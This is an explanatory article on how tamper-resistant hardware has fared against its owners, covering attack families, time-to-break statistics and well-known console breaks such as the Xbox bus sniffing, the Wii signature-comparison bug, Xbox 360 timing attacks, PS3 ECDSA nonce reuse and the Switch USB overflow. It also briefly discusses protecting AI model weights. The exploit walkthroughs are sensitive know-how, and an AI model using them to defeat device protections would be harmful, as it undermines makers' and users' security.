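# How tamper-resistant hardware has fared against owners who hold it

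## What it means to hide a secret from the person who holds the machine

Tamper-resistant hardware is equipment designed to make it hard to read or alter what it protects, even for someone holding it. Most people carry some, since the chip in a bank card and the SIM in a phone each contain a key that the holder never sees. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020) traces the idea back to weighted naval codebooks, which a crew could throw overboard, and to Russian cipher pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burned furiously once lit. Those precautions were meant for an enemy who might seize the secrets, but many newer devices keep secrets from the customer who paid for them, because the seller's income depends on it. A console maker sells the machine cheaply and earns the money back on games, and a satellite broadcaster charges for channels whose signal reaches every dish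 anyway.

Ordinary computer security assumes that a machine's owner is defending it and uses locks, guards and firewalls to keep attackers away. According to USENIX's summary of *Tamper Resistance*, a 1996 conference talk, Markus Kuhn observed that cryptographic security usually assumes attackers can neither reach the keys nor watch the computation, whereas pay television gives them the hardware. Microsoft was long pessimistic about such cases. The third of its "immutable laws" of security held that a computer to which a bad guy has unrestricted physical access is no longer yours. *Hardening with Hardware*, a slide deck by Weston, a Microsoft device-security manager, quoted the law, added "We aspire to do more", and pointed to the defences in the Xbox One X, a console that has to be protected from the person who bought it.

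Anderson and Kuhn wrote in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996) that the critical question is whether the opponent can be alone with the device. Banks at the time checked customers' PINs with a security module, in effect a small safe with a computer inside. A service engineer could have disabled its alarms on one visit and taken the keys on the next. The banks accepted this risk because they kept the module in an observed computer room and closely controlled service visits, whereas nobody supervises an owner who has the device at home.

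The buyer can also replace a device destroyed during study. Working out a chip's circuit means etching it away layer by layer, and Anderson and Kuhn reported that a Cambridge laboratory usually needed about six examples to get a design right. Intel's 80386 processor took the laboratory two weeks. Anyone can buy six consoles at the shop price, while six bank security modules are hard to obtain.

The attacker can also wait for better tools, whereas the maker has to settle the design before the first unit ships. Anderson recounts that in 2001 he advised the chip maker Actel on a product with countermeasures to every attack its designers then knew. By about 2009, his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov was reading its keys from the faint light that transistors give off as they switch, a method first used against cryptography in 2008.

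IBM engineers proposed a scale in 1991 that is still used to classify attackers by their skill and resources. It runs from "clever outsiders" with modest equipment, through "knowledgeable insiders", to "funded organisations" that can assemble teams of specialists and buy the best instruments. Anderson considers it somewhat dated, because outsiders can now rent what only funded organisations used to own. He puts the rent for a focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and lays down wiring on a chip with a precision of tens of nanometres, at about a hundred dollars an hour. The scale is more useful for describing a state, which can combine the instruments and specialists with years of work.

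### One device, from the factory to the running program

A company might make a box that plays rented films. It would want the box to run only the company's programs and never to release a film in a form the owner could copy.

At the factory, the maker burns a random number into microscopic fuses on the device's main chip. This per-device key is unique to one unit, so extracting it exposes only that unit. The maker may also burn in a global secret, a number shared by many units, and extracting it once exposes all of them. iPhones have both kinds, and Apple defines the group ID in its processors as like the unique ID, "but common to every processor in a class". The owner can get at the fuses only by taking the chip apart. Anderson describes stripping it one layer at a time and applying a suitable chemical stain to make the fuses visible. This destroys the chip, so he rates the method as of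 limited interest against keys that differ in each device. Losing one chip matters little when the key is a global secret, because the key exposes every other unit that shares it.

When the owner switches the box on, the chip first runs its boot ROM, code that is fixed in the silicon, so neither the manufacturer nor the owner can change it. But the chip also needs a supply voltage, a clock signal to pace it and a reset line to restart it, and these typically come in through pins that the owner can reach with a soldering iron.

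The boot ROM's main job is to load the next program, which sits on a separate flash memory chip. The owner can unsolder that chip, read it, copy it and rewrite it, so the boot ROM first checks the program's digital signature. Only the maker can compute this number, using a private key that never leaves its premises, but the box can verify it with a matching public key. If the owner changes one bit of the program, the check fails and the box stops. Each program checks the next in the same way, up to the film player. This sequence is called a chain of trust, and Apple describes one for its own devices that begins in the boot ROM. The chain still has weaknesses. An old program with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the box needs a reliable record of which versions are too old to run. Each check also ends in a yes-or-no decision inside the chip, and the owner can learn exactly when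 that happens.

The film player is too large for the chip's own memory, so part of it sits in working memory on separate chips. The wires between them are exposed on the circuit board, and an owner can attach an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. The usual defence is to encrypt everything that leaves the processor, though encryption alone may not be enough. The DS5002, a security processor of the mid-1990s, encrypted its memory, and Kuhn broke it without knowing the cipher. As Anderson recounts, he tried each possible value of one instruction byte until the chip output a byte on an external port. From such reactions he worked out how the chip encrypted a few bytes, then wrote a short encrypted program that dumped the whole memory. The processor did not check whether the bytes coming back were the ones it had stored. Later designs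 add that check and another for stale data, since an owner could otherwise record an encrypted value and put it back later. TU Graz's *iOS Platform Security* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, lists both protections for the part of an iPhone that guards its keys.

Once the film player is running, the film exists unencrypted inside the chip, because otherwise no one could watch it. The owner cannot change the program but controls much of its input, such as files, network messages and commands from a remote control. The owner can also measure the current the chip draws while it uses the key. Many makers therefore keep the keys out of the main processor's reach in a secure element, a separate chip or isolated processor that stores keys and limits how they are used. Server makers use a related design, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected region of a processor meant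 to keep data secret from the machine's operator.

Most of this design forces the owner to attack the chip instead of the circuit board. In *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor note that the features an attacker has to manipulate on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so the tools are cheaper and the wiring is far easier to understand. Many designers stop at protecting the board because they reckon that an attack on the chip would cost more than it would yield. Harrison and colleagues accept this reasoning for most products, but they want defences inside the chip as well for highly critical systems with nation-state adversaries.

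### Four families of attack, and the way round

*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) sorts attacks on smartcards into four families, a classification that also works for larger devices.

Software attacks go through the device's normal connections. The owner sends something the programmer did not foresee, such as a string longer than the space set aside for it, and the device runs the owner's instructions.

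A side channel leaks information about a secret through power use, timing or radiation. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different instructions, so someone who records the current closely enough can calculate the key. When the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to do this in 1998, all the smartcards on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, according to Anderson.

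Fault injection, or glitching, means briefly disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that it makes an error that helps the attacker. The chip might skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. Anderson and Kuhn describe a loop that should send out a short answer but misses its stopping point and sends out the rest of the memory as well.

An invasive attack opens the chip package to read or alter the circuit. Fuming nitric acid dissolves the resin around the chip, and the attacker then places needles on the wires inside. In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn priced a complete probing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars, and thought a patient buyer of second-hand parts could assemble one for under ten thousand.

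Invasive attacks take hours or weeks and destroy the card's packaging. Non-invasive attacks leave the card unharmed, and once an attacker has prepared one for a given type of card, they can usually repeat it on another within seconds. Kömmerling and Kuhn had many times seen pay-TV pirates open a card to learn how it worked, then use that knowledge to build a cheap attack that didn't require opening the card. The cost of the first break is therefore a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

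An owner can sometimes get the protected content or function without extracting the key, which is called a bypass. Some early pay-TV cards came with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster then sent signals that switched off the ones the subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a higher voltage to record the change, and it received that voltage through a separate contact. Anderson and Kuhn report that subscribers covered this contact with tape and could then cancel the subscription and keep the channels, without breaking the cipher or learning the key.

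Some devices also use tamper response, which means they detect interference and erase the secret. In the banks' security module, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Smartcard makers later laid a fine zigzag of sensor wire over the chip, with logic that overwrote the keys if it found a break. But a smartcard has no battery, so the logic can act only once someone supplies power, and Anderson calls it straightforward to cut through an unpowered shield. A battery-powered module can be designed to erase itself when it freezes, to defeat attackers who chill memory to preserve its contents, but it may then not survive an aircraft hold at −40 °C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that arrived dead.

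### Three results that all go by the name "hacked"

People call a device hacked whether someone has run their own code on it, extracted its per-device key, or extracted a global secret. The consequences for the maker are very different. An owner who can run their own code can install another operating system or play copied games. An attacker who has the per-device key can decrypt what that unit stored or impersonate it. If someone extracts a global secret, the maker can lose control of every unit sold.

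An iPhone shows how the first can happen without the others. Its keys sit in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor core with its own operating system and with memory that the main processor cannot read. The main processor sends requests and receives answers through a kind of mailbox. According to Apple, when a file needs decrypting, the enclave passes the key to a dedicated encryption circuit over a channel that the main processor cannot see. An attacker who takes over the kernel, the core of the main operating system, can run any program on the main processor and read files that the phone has already unlocked, but the key stays where it was. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* claims only that the design aims to keep user data secure in this situation, while TU Graz's *iOS Platform Security* (2026) states that even privileged exploits cannot reach key material. Both describe the design, and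 a flaw in the enclave's own software or silicon could still expose the keys. The separation also works in the other direction, since a key that decrypts the maker's programs lets whoever finds it read them but not sign altered ones.

How far the damage spreads depends a good deal on what the units share. Anderson notes that pay-TV cards often contained one shared key, so a single compromise let pirates counterfeit cards in quantity, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can loot only one account. Giving each device its own key does not rule out a class break, which is an attack that, once found, works on every unit of a design. Schneier (2016) explains the idea in *Class Breaks* with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the work must be repeated for the next lock. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let one person make a card that opens every door of that design,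 and let anyone else do so once the method is public. Extracting a global secret is a class break, and so is finding a software error that any owner can trigger. Per-device keys still help against the software error, because the attacker must have each unit within reach and repeat the work on it.

After a break, the maker's position depends on renewability, the ability to replace keys, cards or software. The pay-TV industry relied on it. Cards were cheap to replace, and broadcasters also issued cards that held several keys or algorithms, only some of them in use. When pirate cards appeared, broadcasters activated the unused ones over the air, and the pirates' customers lost their picture until the pirates repeated the attack. A maker can repair a boot ROM only by replacing the chip. Renewal also protects only what the maker has yet to send out, so it can't help with a film that someone has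 already decrypted and copied.

Model weights are harder to protect than the film. They are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, billions of them or more, and a comparatively short program uses them to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model on any computer with enough memory and processing power, without the developer's servers or consent. A broadcaster can retire a key because the pirate still needs tomorrow's signal, but the holder of copied weights needs nothing further from the developer, and releasing a better model does not take back the old one. Per-device keys also help less than they do elsewhere. Each server may encrypt the weights under its own key, but the underlying numbers are the same on every server that runs the model, which makes them a global secret that one machine's key may be enough to expose. If reading that key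 from the chip's fuses destroys the chip, an attacker who has already copied the encrypted file can still decrypt it.

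## How a time to break is counted

Measuring how long a device held out requires first deciding what counts as hacked. A slide in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) lists a time for nearly all of thirteen consumer products. The talk, given at a congress in Berlin, explained how the console-hacking group fail0verflow had broken Sony's PlayStation 3. Michael Steil, a guest from outside the group, presented the slide. He had shown an earlier version three years before in a talk on the Xbox 360, *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (Steil and Domke, 2007).

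| Device | Year on the slide | Protection | Time to break | Attackers' aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | ? | ? | Piracy |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux |
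| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | As Xbox, plus encrypted programs and memory, hypervisor, eFuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | As Xbox, plus encrypted programs, hypervisor, eFuses, isolated processor | 4 years, then revised to 12 months | Homebrew, piracy |
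| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, SIM unlocking |
| iPad | 2010 | As iPhone | 1 day | Homebrew |

Homebrew means programs that hobbyists write for a machine without its maker's approval. A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls what that system can access. eFuses are fuses that a chip can blow while in use, for instance to record an update.

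The PlayStation 2 has no time to break, so twelve devices remain, with the iPod's "under 12" treated as 12. In order, the times in months are 0.03, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 12, 12 and 48. The median is 3.5 months. The mean is 8.4 months because the PlayStation 3 accounts for 48 of the 101 total months. If it lasted only 12 months, the mean drops to 5.4 and the median stays the same. The dispute over the PlayStation 3 therefore greatly affects the longest time but not the typical one.

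Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, saw a fairly clear correlation between the quality of a device's security and the time it took to hack, but the fit looks loose. The iPhone had signed and encrypted start-up code and lasted 11 days, whereas the GameCube only encrypted its start-up code and lasted a year. Steil attributed the GameCube's survival to neglect, since it came out at about the same time as the more powerful Xbox and much of the hacker community finished with the Xbox first. Steil told the Berlin audience that the iPad was the "same thing" as the iPhone, according to DLA Piper's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a law firm's transcript of the talk. The iPad's attackers could draw on about three years of work on the iPhone, which the iPad's time of "1 day" does not include.

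### The PlayStation 3 and the choice of a starting date

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. The slim model of September 2009 lacked it. In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for hacking iPhones, got into the hypervisor, and in April Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles that took its latest update. In August a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that let the console run copied games. In December fail0verflow showed that it had calculated some of Sony's private signing keys.

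Those dates allow eight ways of counting, with results from 4 months to 49:

| Clock starts | Hotz, January 2010 | Dongle, August 2010 | Signing keys, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, November 2006 | 38 | 45 | 49 |
| Slim model, September 2009 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Removal from older consoles, April 2010 | before the start | 4 | 8 |

Steil's "4 years" could be the time to either the dongle or the keys. Teaching slides from the University of Arizona give "more than three years", counting only to Hotz's hack. Steil's revised figure of 12 months is counted "from the point when the system was closed" and is closest to the interval between the slim model and the dongle.

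Steil restarted the clock because of the hackers' motives. By his account, the people who first broke the machines on his list, except the PlayStation 2, wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed as a side effect. PlayStation 3 owners already had Linux through OtherOS, he argued, so skilled people left the console alone. He even claimed that nobody would have hacked it if Sony had kept OtherOS. Marcan, a member of the group, supported him in the comments under samzenpus's *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (2010), writing that he had yet to meet anyone who was seriously trying before Sony dropped OtherOS and who then did something worth mentioning. But Marcan was defending his own group's talk and could speak only for the people he knew.

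The theory at least predates the break. In December 2008, nine months before the slim model, grammerjack noted in *Tech Talk on Wii security model (and breaking it)* that the PlayStation 3 was the only current console still unbroken, although its security seemed somewhat weaker than the Xbox 360's. The post gave official Linux support as the likely reason.

GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* found the theory that official Linux had protected the PlayStation 3 too idealistic. Chips that let a console play copied games were a big business, and plenty of people had been trying to break the PlayStation 3 long before Sony removed Linux. A reader at OSnews (2010) added that official Linux had not protected the PlayStation 2. A Slashdot reader thought that the PlayStation 3's outer defences were simply good and closed off routes that had worked on other consoles. The dongle also counts against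 the theory. Steil conceded that it was the first case in which a company broke a console before hobbyists did, and in which piracy seemed a key motive.

But GamesIndustry.biz also accepted that the most inventive hackers had mostly stayed away while Linux was available, and that those who remained lacked the skill. Both sides can therefore agree that hackers' attention affected how long the console took to break. The stronger claim, that motive decides whether a device survives, rests largely on this one console, which can support either theory depending on whose motives are counted.

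Even if Steil is right about motive, his starting date is a problem because he chose it after he knew the outcome. Almost any break follows a period of serious work, and counting only from the start of that work can make a long survival look ordinary. An unbroken device can be dismissed as one that nobody good has tried to break, and a broken one can be timed from a recent start, so no device could ever count as strong. Steil also didn't apply the rule to the whole list. By his own account, hackers neglected the GameCube until they were done with the Xbox, which took four months. Treated like the PlayStation 3, the GameCube would have lasted about eight months, but he left it at twelve.

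Counting from release makes a device that attackers ignored look stronger than it was, but counting from a date chosen afterwards makes it look weaker, by an amount that depends on who chooses the date. It is safer to count from release for every device and to record separately when skilled people took an interest in it.

### Which event stops the clock

The end date is just as open to argument. By 2006, hackers had rewritten the software in the Xbox 360's disc drive to accept copied games, but Steil left this out. Felix Domke, who gave the 2007 talk with him, explained in a comment on Steil's article that this hack was separate from the one that allowed homebrew. He suggested that the drive might deserve its own row. The group made the same choice in Berlin, where a speaker said that they could mark the whole Xbox 360 as broken because of its drives, but "we don't care about piracy". Microsoft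 presumably did care, since it earns its money on games, and for its purposes a count that ignores piracy overstates how long the console's protection lasted.

The slide gives one month for the Wii but does not identify the event it counts. According to the Berlin speakers, chips fitted to the drive allowed pirated games more or less from the beginning, but the console was "fully broken" only after a year. Bushing, another member, gave the first demonstration of unapproved code on the Wii in December 2007, about 13 months after release. Using that date for the Wii would raise the median of the twelve devices from 3.5 months to 5. The iPhone's entry changed from one month in the 2007 version to 11 days in the 2010 version, also without a named event.

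Timing a device to its first partial break makes it look weak if the reader takes that break for a complete one, while timing it to a complete break hides losses that the maker has already suffered. A usable record states which event was timed and has separate columns for running unauthorized code, copying games and extracting keys.

Some breaks also stay private. Nintendo launched the Wii U in late 2012, and fail0verflow reached most of its goals within 30 days, according to the group's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)*. About 31 trusted people got access to the work. The group held back its main exploit because it expected most users to be pirates and saw little interest from hobbyists. A year later, *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013) reported that the group had copied the main processor's boot ROM after 8 days, extracted its keys after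 11, and copied the security processor's boot ROM after 14. The group was still missing one key from the start-up sequence.

Relying on later public reports would give a very different time to break. hexkyz (2016) dates the first reports of a break into the Wii U's security processor to around December 2015, three years after launch. When fail0verflow released its exploit for Nintendo's next console, the Switch, in April 2018, it acknowledged that several people had independently found the same flaw in the boot ROM. The group had told Google about the flaw 90 days earlier because Android devices often use the same family of chips, according to Gizmodo Australia (2018).

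Undisclosed breaks make the time to break look longer in public records than it was. The error has no obvious limit, since a pirate with a product in development or a state agency has good reason to keep a break secret. Unproven claims can make the time look shorter, by stopping the count before anyone has broken the device. Comex and colleagues listed a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the copied data, beside each milestone. A hash can show that someone held a file on a given day without revealing its contents, if they published the hash at the time.

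### Effort, and devices that nobody has broken yet

Steil's slide has no column for labour or money, so a month could mean a few evenings by one student or full-time work by a company. Readers of his article disagreed about what it took to break the original Xbox. One remembered expensive university equipment, while another said the equipment cost under $200 and only one console was lost, destroyed out of curiosity.

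Suppose that each competent team has a small chance *p* of breaking a device in any month, and that *n* teams work independently. The expected time to break is then roughly 1/(*np*) months. If *p* is 2 per cent, one team needs about 50 months on average and ten teams need about five on the same hardware. A device can therefore survive for a long time because it is strong (small *p*) or because few teams are attacking it (small *n*), and the survival time alone does not show which. Real teams share discoveries and learn as they go, so the formula is only a guide, but the fewer teams attack a device, the stronger its survival time makes it look.

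Some devices are still unbroken when a list is compiled. Steil's talk in December 2007 listed the PlayStation 3 as "not yet". Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the console was 13 months old and its time to break was known only to be at least that long. Leaving it out gives a mean of 5.3 months for the other ten timed devices. Counting it as broken on the day of the talk gives a mean of 6.0 months for all eleven. It was actually broken 48 months after release, which raises the mean for the eleven to 9.2 months. Both shortcuts gave too low a mean, as they usually will, because the devices that last longest are the most likely to be unbroken at the time of counting. Treating "not yet" as "never" overstates how long devices last. The median of the eleven was 4 months both before and after the PlayStation 3 was broken, because the console had already outlasted the middle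 of the list by the time of the talk. For more detailed analysis, the standard Kaplan–Meier method counts an unbroken device as a survivor up to its present age and makes no assumption about what happens afterwards.

Censoring also weakens Steil's observation that newer devices are broken faster, a trend he attributed to a growing number of hackers. A product released in 2010 could be listed as broken in a December 2010 table only if it had lasted less than a year.

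The median also depends on which devices are counted. One reader of Steil's article pointed out that it omitted the Dreamcast, an older console, and another replied that the Dreamcast ran games burned onto ordinary discs without any hack. Counting it as zero months would lower the median to 3 months. Including devices that nobody cared to attack would probably raise it. Steil wrote that every *popular* locked-down system had ended up running arbitrary code, and talks at hacker congresses seldom cover unpopular ones.

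## Consoles opened through wiring, software errors and lost keys

The people who broke the best-documented consoles seldom had to look inside a chip, because they found unprotected wiring or software errors. In one case, they calculated the maker's private key from its signatures.

### The original Xbox and the key on a fast wire

Microsoft released the Xbox in late 2001 and built it mostly from ordinary PC parts. Its boot ROM was only 512 bytes and sat in the Southbridge, a support chip that connects the disks and controllers. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that the processor would have been the ideal place for the ROM, but Microsoft could not then have used cheap off-the-shelf Intel chips. So each time the console started, the boot code crossed the circuit board unencrypted, along with the key to the next program. A former employee later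 confirmed that Microsoft's developers thought nobody could eavesdrop on such a fast connection.

Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, began by unsoldering the flash memory chip and reading it. He found what looked like boot code, but its decryption routine turned the rest of the chip's contents into noise. When he erased that code, the console still started, so the real boot code had to be somewhere else. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) took the erased code for a decoy. According to Steil, it was an old version that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident, and the company was lucky that the tools had not included the current one.

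Huang then compared ways of reaching the real code. Opening the Southbridge would have required chip-stripping equipment and an electron microscope. Tapping the main memory meant connecting to 128 data pins through four adapters at about $600 each. The link between the Southbridge and the neighbouring chip had only ten signals, which ran across the board in straight lines. A commercial analyser for that link cost upward of $25,000, so he designed a small circuit board, which a manufacturer made for $33. He shaped its edge with a belt sander, glued it in place and soldered it to the Xbox under a microscope. It fed the signals to a programmable chip left over from his thesis work, for which a suitable replacement cost about $50. The board captured data without addresses, so he could not tell which bytes were the key. He tried each 16-byte stretch in turn until the decrypted output stopped looking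 random.

Huang's memo is dated 26 May 2002, about six months after the Xbox's release. A reader of Steil's later article remembered the equipment costing under $200, and the prices support this, but Huang also had the MIT hardware laboratory and the skills of someone writing a thesis on high-performance computing.

Every Xbox held the same key, so finding it in one console exposed them all. Other hackers soon noticed that the boot ROM's check on the next program was ineffective. The ROM decrypted the program and checked only the last four bytes, which works with a cipher where one altered byte garbles everything after it. Microsoft had used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could change anything except the ending. Companies began to sell modchips, small circuits that an owner adds to a console to change what it runs. The first needed 31 soldered wires, and later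 ones needed nine or just pressed against the board.

Microsoft scrapped thousands of Southbridge chips, changed the key and added what looked like a proper check. Two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, members of the Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot ROM by connecting one processor pin to ground. Grounding this pin, a leftover from 1980s PCs, forces one bit of every address to zero, so the processor started from the rewritable flash memory while the boot ROM remained readable. The new check was no better than the old one, because flipping two particular bits leaves its result unchanged. Microsoft had built it from the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, although a standard cryptography textbook warned against using that algorithm in this way.

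The Linux group also found ways in that did not involve attacking the start-up code. Xbox games loaded saved games from ordinary USB sticks, and several did not check the length of text such as the player's name. An overlong name could carry a program, which then had full control of the machine because every game ran with full control. The group had this working in January 2003, tried to negotiate with Microsoft, and published it in July. It then used the same access to replace the font files on the hard disk, the only files the console's menu program loaded without checking. Microsoft corrected the menu program and blocked the old version. The hackers turned to a second program with the same font error and, when Microsoft blocked that, to a third. Microsoft could not block the third because online games ran it whenever they started.

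### The Wii's exposed memory and faulty comparison

Nintendo's Wii, released in November 2006, could also run games for the older GameCube. In that mode a program could see only part of the memory, but the console did not clear the rest, which still held keys. A group called Team Twiizers ran its own program in GameCube mode and bridged contacts on the circuit board with tweezers. This changed which part of the memory the program could see, so the group could copy the hidden contents piece by piece, including a key that all Wiis shared. The group demonstrated the attack publicly in December 2007, and its members later helped to form fail0verflow.

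The shared key let people decrypt Nintendo's programs, but the console still ran only signed ones. The group then found an error in the signature check. The Wii used RSA signatures, which a device verifies by raising the signature to a fixed power, taking the remainder after division by a large number, and comparing the result with a hash of the program. Nintendo's code compared them with a function meant for text, which treats a zero byte as the end of the text. A signature of all zeros stays zero when raised to any power. If the program's hash also begins with a zero byte, the function treats both as empty text and reports a match. About one hash in 256 begins with a zero byte, so a forger could change unused bytes in the program until its hash did, which takes a PC a moment.

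Nintendo could correct the error in most of its software, but the same comparison was in the bootloader, an early start-up program that it could not replace on consoles already sold. By December 2010, bushing and colleagues counted 73 million Wiis, 30 million of them with a vulnerable bootloader. They also counted a million users of their Homebrew Channel, a menu for launching unapproved programs, and nine Nintendo updates in three years that together added one real feature.

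### The Xbox 360 and its many openings

Microsoft designed the Xbox 360, released in November 2005, far more carefully, but it bought the disc drives from other companies. The processor and the drive shared a key unique to each console, and an early drive kept its copy unencrypted on a separate memory chip. Harrison and colleagues describe how hackers read the key, wrote drive software that accepted copied games, and put the key back so that the processor still recognised the drive. Hackers could extract the key from later drives by forcing the tray half open with the power off. Microsoft then permanently wired a write-protection pin inside the drive controller's package, and hackers drilled into the package to cut the wire.

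Hackers broke the hypervisor about a year after release. In October 2006 Microsoft issued a version with an error in how it handled requests from games. Each request carried a 64-bit number that selected a routine. The hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits, then used all 64 to find the routine's address. The upper bits also determined whether the processor treated memory as encrypted, so an attacker could direct the hypervisor to unencrypted memory and a routine of their own. Hackers delivered the attack through a doctored file in the game *King Kong*. Microsoft corrected the error in January 2007.

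Owners of updated consoles wanted the flawed version back, but eFuses recorded the oldest version that each console could run. An authentication code protected that record. The console checked a submitted code byte by byte and stopped at the first mismatch, so a correct first byte made the comparison take slightly longer. Owners attached a small microcontroller that submitted a guess, timed the rejection and tried again. Finding a 16-byte code one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Harrison and colleagues report that the microcontroller could get past the fuse check within a day.

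In 2009 hackers made the old hypervisor attack more convenient by having it load each time the console started, without the game it had previously needed. To do this, they rewrote the unprotected program on the chip that manages the console's power and used JTAG, a debugging connection that Microsoft had left active on the graphics chip. Gamers came to call any modified console "JTAG'd", although the wiring was only a way to load a software exploit. The later reset glitch was a separate method that disturbed the processor itself.

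Harrison and colleagues consider the final Xbox 360 circuit board secure against physical attack. In March 2025, more than 19 years after the console's release, Ryan Miceli published Bad Update, which defeats the hypervisor on the last official software without wiring. An owner loads a modified saved game from a USB stick. The attack fails more often than it succeeds, and the owner must repeat it after every restart. It also works on the boards that had resisted modchips.

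### The PlayStation 3 and the repeated number

In August 2010, a USB dongle opened the PlayStation 3 to copied games by imitating a hub with several devices plugged into it. The fake devices sent false descriptions that corrupted the operating system's memory and gave the dongle control. The dongle did not break the hypervisor, and pirates did not need it to, because the hypervisor never checked that only Sony's code was running.

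fail0verflow wanted the keys as well. Sony's isolated processor ran small programs called loaders, which decrypted and checked everything else. Each loader copied in a list of software that Sony no longer trusted and relied on the list itself to state its length. The group supplied a list that was too long, so that the copy overwrote the loader's own code, and extracted the decryption keys. It could now read the signatures on Sony's programs, and it noticed that one of the two numbers in them was always the same.

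Sony signed with ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. The private key is a number *k*. To sign a program whose hash is *e*, the signer picks a fresh random number *m* and computes two numbers, *R* and *S*. *G* is a public point on the curve, and *R* is the horizontal coordinate of the point *mG*. Working back from *R* to *m* is too hard for any known computer. The second number is

*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

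The arithmetic is modulo a public number *N*, so results wrap around at *N* and division means multiplying by an inverse. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *m*. But if the signer uses the same *m* twice, *R* is also the same, and two signatures give two equations:

*S*₁ = (*e*₁ + *kR*) / *m*

*S*₂ = (*e*₂ + *kR*) / *m*

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key:

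*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / *m*, so *m* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

Everything on the right is known. Putting *m* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*k* = (*mS*₁ − *e*₁) / *R*

Here is an example with small numbers. Let *N* = 23, *k* = 7, *m* = 3 and *R* = 5, and let the two hashes be 10 and 4. The signatures are then *S*₁ = (10 + 35)/3 = 15 and *S*₂ = (4 + 35)/3 = 13. An outsider can calculate *m* = (10 − 4)/(15 − 13) = 3, and then *k* = (3 × 15 − 10)/5 = 7.

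The private key had never been inside any PlayStation 3, so tamper resistance in the console could not have protected it. Sony could issue new software with new keys, but two of the loaders were permanent, and bushing and colleagues concluded that the chain of trust was broken for every console already sold.

### The Switch and an error in silicon

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia processor. The processor's boot ROM had a recovery mode, meant for factories and repairs, that accepted instructions over USB. An owner could enter it by holding down two buttons and using something such as a bent paper clip to connect two contacts in the rail where the right-hand controller attaches.

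A computer can request a USB device's status and specify how many bytes to return. The correct answer is two bytes long, but the boot ROM copied as many bytes as the computer requested, up to 65,535, into a much smaller space. The excess overwrote the address where the processor should continue, and the processor jumped to a program that the owner had just sent. This happened before the boot ROM checked any signature, so the owner controlled the console almost from startup. fail0verflow and the researcher Kate Temkin published their versions of the attack in April 2018, 13 months after the console's release.

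Nvidia had provided a way to correct the boot ROM by burning small patches into fuses, but before each console shipped, the factory burned a fuse that blocked further patches. Nintendo could therefore protect only consoles it had not yet made, and it began shipping corrected ones in mid-2018. Owners of these newer consoles later turned to modchips that glitch the processor.

### The PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 in late 2026

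Sony released the PlayStation 5 in November 2020. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* (2026) reported that well-known hackers began discussing a leak on 31 December 2025 that allegedly contained the console's boot ROM keys. TechSpot reported that a second hacker had corroborated the leak. Sony cannot replace such keys on existing consoles, but Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* (2026) noted that they do not open a console by themselves. The reports are vague about what the keys do. TechSpot wrote that they verify the signature on the next program. A key that only verifies signatures is harmless to publish because it cannot make new ones. A leak would matter more if the keys also decrypt the start-up code, because hackers could then study it for errors.

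The breaks that owners have actually used are in software, though claims about these also need checking. A PS5 exploit announced at the end of 2025 sharply raised the price of an old *Star Wars* game. Weeks later, GamesRadar+'s *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars* (2026) explained that Sony had blocked the exploit's second stage on firmware dating back to 2023. Relapse, a later jailbreak that starts from the console's browser, was more useful. It worked on firmware 7.00 to 13.60 and on the newer PS5 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation*. Sony closed it with an update that some new games then required.

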